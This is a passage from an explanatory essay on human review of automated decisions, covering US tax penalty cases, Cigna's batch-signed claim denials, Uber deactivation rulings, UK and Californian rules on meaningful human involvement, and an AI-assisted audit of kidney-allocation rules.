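In 2015, an advisory board to Germany's interior ministry set out stricter conditions for public administration in general. According to the Finnish Government's summary, the board wanted every relevant fact to be known and unambiguous before a fully automated decision, and it ruled out automating decisions that involve discretion.

### The American penalty that needs no approval

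Congress enacted section 6751(b) of the US tax code in 1998 to stop tax agents from threatening unjustified penalties to make taxpayers settle. The section requires written approval from the immediate supervisor of "the individual making such determination" (quoted in National Taxpayer Advocate, 2021). Congress exempted the automatically calculated penalties at issue in *Walquist* and several routine additions to tax, such as those for filing or paying late.

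Craig and Maria Walquist reported $94,114 of income for 2014 and subtracted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", which has no basis in tax law. They also left out $1,215 of unemployment benefits, and a computer match against other records found the underreporting. An IRS program calculated that they owed another $13,832. Because this was more than both $5,000 and 10% of the tax they should have reported, the program added the standard 20% penalty, $2,766. The couple did not answer the program's letter, and no examiner looked at the penalty before the formal notice went out.

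In its reasoning, which Tax Notes reproduces in full, the court found that the penalty fitted the plain words of the exemption because a formula determined both whether it applied and how large it was. The court added that a penalty no human had reviewed could hardly be a "bargaining chip", which was the abuse Congress had in mind. Requiring approval would also have raised the question of who supervises a computer, which the judge answered by quoting "that way madness lies" from *King Lear*.

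This is persuasive on the statute's own terms, although it means that a penalty can need less human approval because no human worked on it. Under the IRS manual, if a taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax, an employee considers her response and that employee's supervisor must approve the penalty before the notice goes out. No one reviews the penalty if she doesn't reply. According to a commentary in Tax Notes, the ruling could harm many poor taxpayers.

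A footnote in the opinion is a bigger problem for this view than the ruling itself. The program miscalculated the tax because it used all the income that third parties had reported, without allowing for the $6,466 that remained on the couple's return after their bogus subtraction. The IRS conceded the error once the case was in court, which cut the extra tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444. The penalty formula was simple and public, but it was correctly applied to the wrong tax figure, and the approval requirement, which might have prompted someone to check that figure, did not apply.

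Later rulings extended the exemption to other penalties. Camp (2023), in *Lesson From The Tax Court*, discusses one such ruling, *Piper Trucking & Leasing v. Commissioner*. The IRS had penalised a business under section 6721, which concerns information returns such as employers' wage reports. According to the extract in Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*, no supervisor had to approve the penalty because a program determined it under subsection (e) after the taxpayer failed to answer a letter. Subsection (e) penalises *intentional* disregard of the filing rules. Intent cannot be calculated, and an unanswered letter is at best indirect evidence of it.

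The Treasury's regulations of December 2024 keep the exemption and mainly settle when a supervisor must approve a penalty. The supervisor can do so at any time before the IRS mails a notice that the taxpayer can contest in the Tax Court (Federal Register, 2024).

None of these American cases involved AI, but they show how a wrong input can go uncorrected when a legal system treats a calculation as decided in advance.

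### Unforeseen facts, repeated errors and old rules

*Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) points out that when organisations delegate decisions to software, people are left with programming it beforehand and observing the results afterwards. Unusual facts in a particular case come up between those two stages. In another 2019 case, the United States Tax Court upheld a computer-generated penalty against a company that had filed its return late. The company's shareholders had obtained an extension and filed their own returns on time, and the IRS had allegedly excused the same penalty in another year on similar facts. The court held that none of this mattered, and perhaps it should not have, but nobody considered it before the IRS imposed the penalty.

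Defenders of the view reply that a good system has a route for exceptional cases. All three countries have one, but they differ in who has to notice that a case is exceptional. Finnish authorities must send cases that need individual consideration to an official, but software can sort cases only by features that somebody thought to include, so it cannot flag a case because of an unforeseen fact. When the software misses a case, the Finnish system depends on the person affected to complain, much as the American one depends on a reply to a letter. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki, who read all the statements submitted during the drafting of the Finnish legislation, criticise digitalisation efforts for overlooking ordinary citizens. According to the headline of the university's release, which India Education Diary republished as *Empowering Citizens*, digital administration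 turns individuals into "quality controllers". Germany's random sample is the better safeguard here because it can catch a problem that neither the programmers nor the taxpayer recognised. But it covers only a fraction of cases, and finding a fault in the sample helps other affected taxpayers only if the office then looks for them.

Because software applies rules consistently, a mistake in it affects everyone to whom the faulty line applies, while a caseworker who misreads a rule harms only the people on her own list. The *Walquist* program's method could have produced errors for other people whose returns had the same feature, but the court had no reason to count them. An authority can address this risk by testing software before release and using version control. If it keeps each dated version of its rules and records which version decided which case, it can find and correct every decision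 a fault affected, which is very hard to do with errors in human judgement.

However, Finland's pre-release check only compares the software with the documents. A program that correctly applies an unlawful rule will pass, so protection against unlawful rules depends on the person who approved the documents. Authorities also don't always do the follow-up that the argument assumes. Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions at three agencies in 2020. According to the Finnish Government, it recommended fuller documentation and closer monitoring of whether the results were correct and lawful.

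Rules can also become unfair over time. The employment office's rate of 40p a mile may be fair when officials choose it and too low eight years later, even though the system still passes every test. Finland requires a new deployment decision when a change means the authority must reassess the conditions for automation, but existing decisions have no expiry date. The authority's duty to monitor quality should catch some outdated rules. A fixed review date would be more reliable, because without one the officials who supposedly decided a case may have retired before the claimant applied.

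### How much of the rule people must know in advance

The argument works best when the people who set a rule could say what the result will be for any set of facts. The 20% penalty and the bank's rule against lending to anyone under 18 both meet that standard, because their results can be worked out by hand. The people who chose these rules knew what they were choosing, and anyone who disagrees can object to the rule itself.

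Even when a rule is known, the people who wrote it must be right that the recorded facts are the ones that matter. In *Walquist* the income figure was wrong. In *Piper Trucking* the program had a record of an unanswered letter, but the statute concerned intent. Officials could reply that they had considered this beforehand and chosen to treat silence as sufficient. But that is a judgement about businesses in general, and the law requires one about the particular business. The German board's insistence on known and unambiguous facts is therefore as important to the argument as Finland's insistence on written rules.

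Machine learning weakens this view's central argument. Kalev and Vranjanin themselves accept that an algorithm may be making the decision once it works out which data to use and how. The bank's committee chose a cut-off of 70 without being able to say which combinations of income, rent and missed payments would produce that score, so it had not decided in advance how to treat the woman who wanted to replace her car.

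## The view that a person must consider each case before it takes effect

People with a stricter view think somebody at the bank should have considered the woman's loan application before the refusal letter went out.

Supporters of this view argue that an organisation owes its duty to each person separately. A benefits office that decides 98 out of 100 claims correctly has a good record, but it has still failed the two claimants it wrongly refused. Facts also differ in ways that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. A gap in a claimant's earnings may mean that she lost her job, that she had a baby, or that the program missed one of her two monthly pay dates, and a person who opens the file can ask which. Finally, a person decides a case only if she can decide it either way, so a clerk whose screen offers only a "confirm" button is not deciding, however carefully she reads the file.

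A person has to review the decision before it takes effect because some losses are hard to undo. A driver who loses access to a ride-hailing app on Monday cannot earn that week's fares, even if the company apologises on Friday.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this view to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the principle beyond the courts, and Article 22 of the GDPR kept it. The Article 29 Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition rather than a right that people must invoke. On that reading, it also protects people who never complain, including those who don't know that their refusal was automated.

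### The UK regulator's draft criteria

The ICO spelled out what a real review involves in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO says, a person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
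- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks. If a lender checks 5% of its automatic refusals and finds nothing wrong, the other 95% are still solely automated. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation should record how a human was involved.

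The ICO also rejects the common defence that people were involved in a system's decisions because they designed or built it. That work happens long before anyone knows whom the decisions will affect. Typing in the data, another common defence, does not count as involvement either if the software then decides.

The draft is less strict about simple rules than this suggests. If a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, the ICO treats the choice as the business's own decision, which the software applies. The ICO therefore accepts that people can decide by setting a rule, but only if the rule involves no evaluation of personal information. It also lists working out someone's tax among the decisions with legal effect. A fixed savings limit for a benefit may or may not qualify as a simple rule of this kind.

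The ICO's example of sufficient involvement also requires little of the reviewer. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The example does not require the manager to ask the employee why she was late.

The criteria are not final. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office opened consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the statutory code before the end of 2026, and the ICO has been collecting evidence on AI agents for it. Until the guidance or the code is final, UK organisations have the statutory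 phrase "no meaningful human involvement" and a good indication of how the regulator interprets it.

### California's shorter definition

California's privacy regulations contain a similar three-part test. The human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision. She must review and analyse that output along with any other information relevant to the decision. She must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

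A reviewer who sees only a score and a proposed result would probably fail both tests, because she has no other information to analyse. But the Californian definition does not mention spot checks or records, and it sets no explicit deadline for the review. A business could therefore dispute these points in California, while the ICO's draft would settle them against it.

Both tests determine whether a decision counts as automated, and so whether certain protections apply, but neither requires a business to have a person consider ordinary refusals. A Californian business whose reviewers meet the definition avoids the state's duties on automated decisions, and a UK organisation with meaningful human involvement is not subject to Articles 22A to 22D. These exemptions give organisations a reason to employ reviewers, but also to exaggerate what the reviewers do.

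### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna had built it more than a decade earlier under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who advised insurers on cutting costs.

Muney's team listed tests and procedures, along with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. When a claim arrived, software compared the procedure with the diagnosis. If the pair did not match the list, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that the medical directors signed the denials electronically in batches, without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. The patient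 received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. Even if the 1.2-second average is wrong, a doctor who worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else would have had about 9.6 seconds per claim, which is too little time for anyone to read a medical record.

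Cost explains the design. Normally, a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, and former executives said that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the PxDx list cost about as much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them without review. In 2014, it considered adding to the list a test for damage to the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating. Officials estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or some $135 per denial. Although they warned in their presentation of "a negative customer experience", Cigna added the test.

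These officials had figures when they decided in advance how to treat a class of claims, but they could not know whether a particular patient needed the test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, which confirmed the diagnosis. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The case gives only limited support to individual review, because the second Cigna doctor apparently consulted his records and still gave a poor reason.

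Cigna called the investigation's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said the system speeds up payment by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and never denies anyone care because it runs after treatment. After patients sued in July 2023, Cigna added that PxDx uses no AI and checks the codes on about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, Healthcare Dive reported.

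A pure coding check would need little medical judgement. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health programmes, automatically block payment of wrongly coded claims. But their system does not reject claims on medical grounds, as ProPublica points out, and van Terheyden's letter gave a medical ground. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the number of denials.

The Cigna case is relevant to whether a medical director's signature reflects meaningful review when software prepares the denials, as an AI model could also do. If Cigna is right that PxDx contains no AI, the case offers no evidence about how often a model makes mistakes. The medical directors had the qualifications called for in the ICO's draft and, at least on paper, the authority, but they did not have the patient's file. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent for denial did not even include basic information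 such as the patient's race and gender.

### What the court allowed in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six patients with health cover through an employer base the lawsuit partly on a promise in Cigna's policies that determinations of medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first of the six, had an ultrasound because her doctor suspected a risk of ovarian cancer, and it revealed a cyst on her ovary. Cigna refused to pay the $198 bill, and she alleges that PxDx was the reason. Cigna has said that ultrasounds do not usually go through the system.

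Cigna asked the federal court in Sacramento to dismiss the case, arguing that it had kept its promise because its doctors are the ones who use the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in March 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna's reading would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd found that this reading conflicts with the plain language of the plan and is an abuse of the insurer's discretion to interpret it.

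He allowed some of the patients to pursue a claim under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty to act in plan members' interests. Some could also continue under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had relied on Cigna's general coverage guidelines without identifying terms in their own plans that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three patients from the case because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their claims.

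The patients could amend the dismissed claims, and Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* predicted that they would. The article also explains that the surviving ERISA claim, for breach of fiduciary duty, can lead to changes in how Cigna handles claims, while a claim for benefits can only get a patient's bill paid.

This was a ruling on the pleadings, so Drozd considered whether the patients had described a plausible legal claim and made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. His reasoning also depends on the wording of the plan. An insurer that promised only "a determination by Cigna" would have a much better defence, unless some other law required a doctor to review the case.

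### State laws that require a doctor to decide

Several states now have such a law. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, and it applies to reviews both before and after treatment. An insurer with a system like PxDx therefore could not avoid the law by arguing that the system doesn't use AI or that the patient had already had the test.

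The wording varies in the states that followed:

| State | In force from | Main rule for denials on medical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part |
| Maryland | October 2025 | AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial |
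| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually, using independent medical judgement |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy. An insurer could argue that a doctor's quick signature gives the denial a second basis, and a plain list of codes may not be an "AI-based algorithm". Arizona's rule comes closest to the view that a person must consider each case, because it places the duty on the doctor and applies regardless of the kind of software. A medical director who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would break it. To prove the violation, a regulator would need records like those ProPublica obtained, which included monthly scorecards of how many PxDx claims each doctor had handled.

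Many American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. ERISA exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance rules. For their members, the promise in the plan document may be the only thing that requires a doctor to decide claims, so the argument in *Kisting-Leung* matters more than the case's preliminary stage suggests.

### Uber had reviewers but could not show what they did

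Cigna recorded how many denials its doctors issued. Uber, by contrast, said that people had reviewed its decisions, but it could not prove that they had done much.

In 2021, a court in Amsterdam ruled on the case of four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Software had used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two employees of Uber's risk team had then made the final decision, which had to be unanimous. The court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*.

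The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's internal protocols required the two employees to analyse facts beyond the software's findings. For three of the drivers, however, Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. It held that these decisions were solely automated and breached Article 22. Uber had interviewed the remaining driver in person before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that there had been real human intervention in that case.

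The barristers' chambers Fountain Court quotes the court's view that Uber's reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber's employees may have studied every file, but the company lost because it did not prove that they had, which is a practical reason to follow the ICO's advice to keep records. The court also gave weight to whether anyone had spoken to the person concerned, which is not among the ICO's five criteria.

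Uber did not comply with the ruling. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The court read the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision as applying only to decisions that are solely automated. It refused the interviewed driver's request for that information because a human had reviewed the case. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, and argues that people have an interest in an explanation whenever an algorithm played a crucial part, even if a human took the final decision.

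A newer case against Uber concerns decisions that apparently had no reviewer. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and blocked others, sometimes permanently, for low customer ratings. The French regulator, the CNIL, which worked on the investigation, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

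Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

### The objection from cost and delay

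Muney defended PxDx by arguing that making doctors review each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would make medicine more expensive. If a doctor had spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, Cigna would have needed about 156 full-time doctors to do 50,000 hours of work in two months. Muney also argued that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unneeded care, since the money ultimately comes from the people they insure.

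The usual answer is that a person needs to review only adverse decisions. Software can approve claims, as Cigna says PxDx does, and reviewers can consider only the cases the organisation wants to refuse. If a review costs more than the claim is worth, the insurer can pay the claim, as Cigna did before it put those tests on the list. Paying some unjustified claims is then part of the cost of running the scheme. Otherwise, patients with valid claims bear the cost if they don't challenge the refusal, and Cigna expected only about 5% of refused patients to appeal.

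This works well for a $198 ultrasound but less well for a tax office. If the office dropped every assessment too small to justify an official's time, it would encourage people to underpay by small amounts. A lender also cannot grant every loan it has no time to review, because each one that fails may cost it thousands of pounds.

The delay caused by individual review is harder to defend when waiting is dangerous. If a bank's software detects a suspicious transfer at 3 a.m., the money may be gone before a reviewer starts work. Defenders of individual review can accept a short automatic hold if someone examines the case promptly and before anything permanent happens. But the ICO's draft lists an automatic freeze on a bank account as an example of what can be a significant decision, and the Dutch authority fined Uber partly for temporary suspensions. A hold can therefore fall under data protection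 rules even if it is short. The bank needs a legal basis for automating it, and the customer needs a quick way to reach someone who can lift it.

Whether the duty achieves anything depends on staffing. The lender that received 10,000 applications a month had seven underwriters, who opened 2,100 files between them. For a person to consider everyone the lender might refuse, underwriters would have to open all 5,000 applications that the rules engine did not approve. At the same pace, that would take 17 underwriters. If the lender hired nobody and had the seven open all 5,000, the average time for each file would fall from 32 minutes to about 13.

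## The view that testing and challenge protect people better than case-by-case review

Supporters of a third view would rather test a system before anyone uses it, monitor its results, and give the people it affects notice and an effective way to challenge its decisions. They think mandatory review often leads people to sign off on decisions with little scrutiny. For example, if the lender's seven underwriters open 5,000 files a month at 13 minutes each, they will sign every file but perhaps examine very little in it.

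Some errors are easier to find by testing than by reading files. If the bank's intake program misses one of an applicant's two monthly pay dates, an underwriter who opens her file just sees a low income, which is common and a good reason to refuse. A tester who compares 500 applicants' recorded income with their payslips might find 40 with exactly half the right figure, and the bank could then correct the error for everyone. The same test would not help an applicant who is back at work after maternity leave lowered her income last year. This view relies on the challenge to protect applicants like her.

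### Ben Green's argument against human oversight policies

Ben Green (2021), an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues against mandatory review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, as Article 22 of the GDPR does; 14 stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm; and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

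All 41 policies depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that people cannot do this reliably, citing experiments in which participants followed bad advice and overrode good advice. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding an official who does very little. Discretion helps little if officials can't tell which recommendations to reject. Requiring "meaningful" input rules out token officials, but it demands a skill that people may lack even when the algorithm's output is explained to them.

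Green then argues that these policies do harm as well as failing to help. An agency might struggle to defend a faulty algorithm that made decisions alone, but if the agency promises that an official will have the final say, the algorithm looks safe enough to adopt, although nobody has fixed it. When it gets a case wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official who approved the decision.

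He instead proposes institutional oversight, which puts the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts an algorithm. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review this justification, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

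For example, a council that wanted a model to flag suspicious housing claims would have to do more than promise that its officers would check every flag. It might have to give officers 200 old claims, some with deliberately wrong flags, and count how many of the wrong flags they caught. If they caught few, the council would have to improve the checks, stop relying on them or drop the model. Elected councillors would see the results before they voted.

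The proposal covers only governments, so it would not apply to the bank. A single approval is also weak evidence of how a system performs three years later, when the council has lost staff or changed a threshold, unless someone keeps monitoring it. Green's doubts about human judgement apply to testers as well, although testers have advantages over reviewers, such as known answers and hundreds of cases to compare.

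Green also doubts that human review works much better after a decision than before it. His argument therefore supports testing but gives little support to the idea that a right to challenge can replace prior review.

### The industry case for a right instead of a ban

Businesses have put more weight on challenge. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank funded by the law firm Hunton & Williams and 56 member companies, set out their case in comments on the Article 29 Working Party's draft guidelines. It wanted Article 22 to be a right that people could invoke, leaving organisations free to automate decisions about anyone who did not invoke it. It wrote that a ban "would unnecessarily preclude certain types of beneficial, legitimate and safe automated decisions". It added that the GDPR's text does not require a ban, that the regulation's other safeguards protect people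 without one, and that a ban would hold back products that use machine learning.

The Working Party's examples of decisions with legal effects included automatically cutting off a customer's phone service because they forgot to pay the bill before going on holiday. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership called this example trivial, because many companies' software simply checks whether the customer has paid. It saw no problem with this if the method does not discriminate and customers can understand and contest the result.

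The argument is sound for an unpaid bill, since an employee who looked at the account would only repeat the check. But the customer is abroad without a working phone, which makes it hard to contest anything. The argument is also weaker for a model's score than for a missed payment, because the customer cannot easily tell whether the score is wrong.

The Working Party kept its reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. Eight years later, the UK moved much closer to what the companies had wanted.

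### How the UK replaced a ban with safeguards

The old Article 22 banned fully automated significant decisions, with exceptions for contract, legal authority and explicit consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now allows organisations to automate such decisions unless a specific restriction applies, but Article 22C requires four safeguards: information about the decision, and the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

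The main restriction protects "special category" data, which includes health, ethnic origin, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Without the person's explicit consent, a fully automated significant decision that uses such data must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The use of the data must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A separate rule bars full automation when an organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using data for purposes such as preventing crime.

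Critics say the main restriction protects the wrong thing. Public Law Project, a legal charity, gave Parliament the example of the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled exams. It marked down disadvantaged students without using any sensitive data. The algorithm was a statistical formula, not a learned model, but a learned model can have the same effect by using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. According to *Mind the Gap* (Sargeant, 2026), the government accepted that more automation could lead to discrimination but judged the risk proportionate to the economic benefit.

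The four safeguards also depend on the affected person taking action. In a letter to the MPs examining the bill, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Big Brother Watch and others (2025) objected that the change leaves individuals to prevent unfair decisions by scrutinising systems they cannot see. This is a serious weakness if few people use their right to challenge. They added that people cannot properly challenge a decision without a personal explanation, which the bill did not clearly require. Public Law Project feared that organisations would publish general information in an obscure privacy notice instead of telling people at the time of the decision.

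The ICO's draft guidance meets some of these objections. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says that a privacy notice alone is not enough. Some decisions, such as freezing a bank account, are serious for some customers and not for others. If an organisation can't confidently tell which cases are serious, the draft encourages it to give everyone the safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The guidance will not bind courts, but courts will have to take the later statutory code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

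Article 22C reflects only part of this view. Its four safeguards include notice and challenge, but none requires an organisation to test its system or monitor the results. Other parts of data protection law still require a risk assessment, and ministers can add safeguards by regulation.

### Does the wording reward token involvement?

The safeguards apply only if a decision has "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase the Act does not define. Sargeant argues that this encourages firms to add token oversight and then claim that the safeguards do not apply. Legally, the claim should fail, because a decision that someone approves without really reviewing it is still solely automated. But the person affected rarely knows what the reviewer did, and a firm that wrongly treats its decisions as human won't send her the information that might lead her to question them.

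Official figures on automated decision-making depend heavily on how organisations label their systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. It explains that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" because a person is involved to some extent. In another survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, so they don't establish how many of the checks would count as meaningful.

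Firms probably have less incentive to exaggerate human review than they used to. Under the old law, a firm could avoid a ban by inventing a human review, but now it usually avoids only the four safeguards. The old incentive remains for decisions that use sensitive data.

Huq points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that a genuine review can also leave someone with fewer rights, even if AI materially influenced the decision. If an underwriter properly considers a loan application but follows the model's bad advice, the applicant has no right under Article 22C to contest the refusal. Sargeant would therefore give everyone refused credit a right to specific reasons, as US law already does, whether a person or a program made the decision.

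Huq argues that a public official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation may need to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. This would bring testing into decisions that a person makes. The argument draws on a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester, in which the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. The education secretary had ordered the council to drop its plan to select pupils, without establishing whether the council could manage the selection if teachers refused to help. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

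### Reviewing 113 rules in place of 21,574 kidneys

Testing can show how often a model is wrong, but experts cannot approve its reasoning in advance if they cannot read it. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (October 2026) reduced a model to rules that people can read. The paper concerns a medical decision and uses only past records, but the method could apply to loans or benefits.

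In the United States, the organisations that recover kidneys from deceased donors offer each one to patients in a set order of priority. Kidneys deteriorate in storage, and in 2023 nearly 30% of those recovered were never transplanted. An organisation that expects a kidney to be hard to place can offer it out of sequence, which may keep it from going unused but passes over patients higher on the list.

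The researchers trained models to estimate the probability *p* that a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated wasting a kidney as twice as bad as leaving the sequence unnecessarily. The expected loss is then 1 − *p* for keeping a kidney in sequence and 0.5*p* for taking it out. These are equal when *p* is 2/3, so a kidney with a lower probability should leave the sequence.

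Each rule describes a group of kidneys, for example by the donor's age and test results, and comes with an estimate of the share that patients accept early. The estimate has a 99% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, and the rule recommends an action only if the whole range is above or below 2/3. The researchers took one set of rules from a single decision tree and another from a large collection of trees. If the two sets conflict, or neither gives a recommendation, the system defers the case. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the rules settled 20,181 (93.5%).

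Clinicians could therefore review the 113 rules behind these recommendations instead of each kidney. There are three possible outcomes for a rule:

| Outcome | What happens to kidneys under the rule | Rules in the trial audit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The system keeps the recommended action, provisionally | 62 |
| Defer | People consider each kidney individually | 43 |
| Deviate | The auditor proposes the opposite action | 8 |

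A language model, not clinicians, carried out this audit as a proof of concept. The model, an OpenAI Codex agent based on GPT-6, also chose the medical literature and developed the criteria. One rule it flagged takes some otherwise good kidneys out of sequence because the donor had a high level of creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. The agent cited recent studies suggesting that such kidneys can still do well. Six of the eight proposed reversals concerned this kind of injury, but the researchers had told the agent to prioritise it, so the audit may have missed other problems.

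Reading the rules can reveal problems that are hard to see in a single case. One rule applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it can never apply to a new kidney. Pollack and colleagues also mention a pattern based on donors shorter than 65 cm, though the medically relevant fact may be that the donor was under two.

But a sensible rule can still be wrong about many of the cases it covers. Overall, the system predicted early acceptance correctly for about 80% of kidneys. When only one set of rules made a recommendation, the figure fell to 57% or 61%, depending on the set. The rule that stops at 2019 takes every kidney it covers out of sequence, although an estimated 50% to 66% of them would find a patient early. This follows from the decision to give wasted kidneys double weight, so reviewers would need to examine that decision as well as the rules.

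With this method, about 4,100 of the 21,574 kidneys (19%) would still need individual human review if clinicians accepted the agent's advice. Rules like these would at least let the bank's risk committee see which combinations of income and missed payments lead to a refusal, which it could not do when it chose a cut-off of 70.

### Software that may approve but not refuse

A simpler compromise lets software approve cases but leaves every refusal to a person. Canada's immigration department began using this design in 2018 for some visitor visa applications from China and India, and later extended it to other countries. The software, which partly uses machine learning, sorts the applications and can find routine applicants eligible. An officer still checks those applicants for other reasons to keep them out, such as a criminal record. The software cannot refuse anyone or recommend refusal,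 so an officer assesses the eligibility of everyone it doesn't approve.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sets rules for federal departments, combines testing and challenge with mandatory human review for the most serious decisions. In the 2021 version, which Green quotes, departments rate each system from level I to level IV by impact. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, even when the answer is no, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also requires departments to test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, give notice and tell people how to challenge a decision.

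The approve-only design puts a person's name on every refusal, but applicants the software does not approve have to wait for an officer while others get a quick answer. If the department keeps all its officers, the queue for an officer should shrink and everyone may benefit, but if it cuts staff because the software handles the easy cases, the remaining applicants may wait longer than before.

Officers may also judge the applicants left for them to review more harshly. Suppose 850 of 1,000 applicants qualify for a visa and the software correctly approves 600. Of the remaining 400, 250 qualify, so the share of unqualified applicants in the officers' queue rises from 15% to 37.5%. An officer who refuses applicants more often may start to expect problems. She may also take the lack of an automatic approval as a warning, when the software's data may just include few applicants with a similar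 work history.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in lending, using a hypothetical lender that hides a model's prediction from the loan officer when the model is too uncertain. Groups with little credit history in the data are more likely to get uncertain predictions, so officers more often review their applications without the model's help. Those reviews take longer and depend more on which officer handles them. The comparison with visas is only an analogy, because a person decides every loan in this example and the researchers did not measure real waiting times or refusals.

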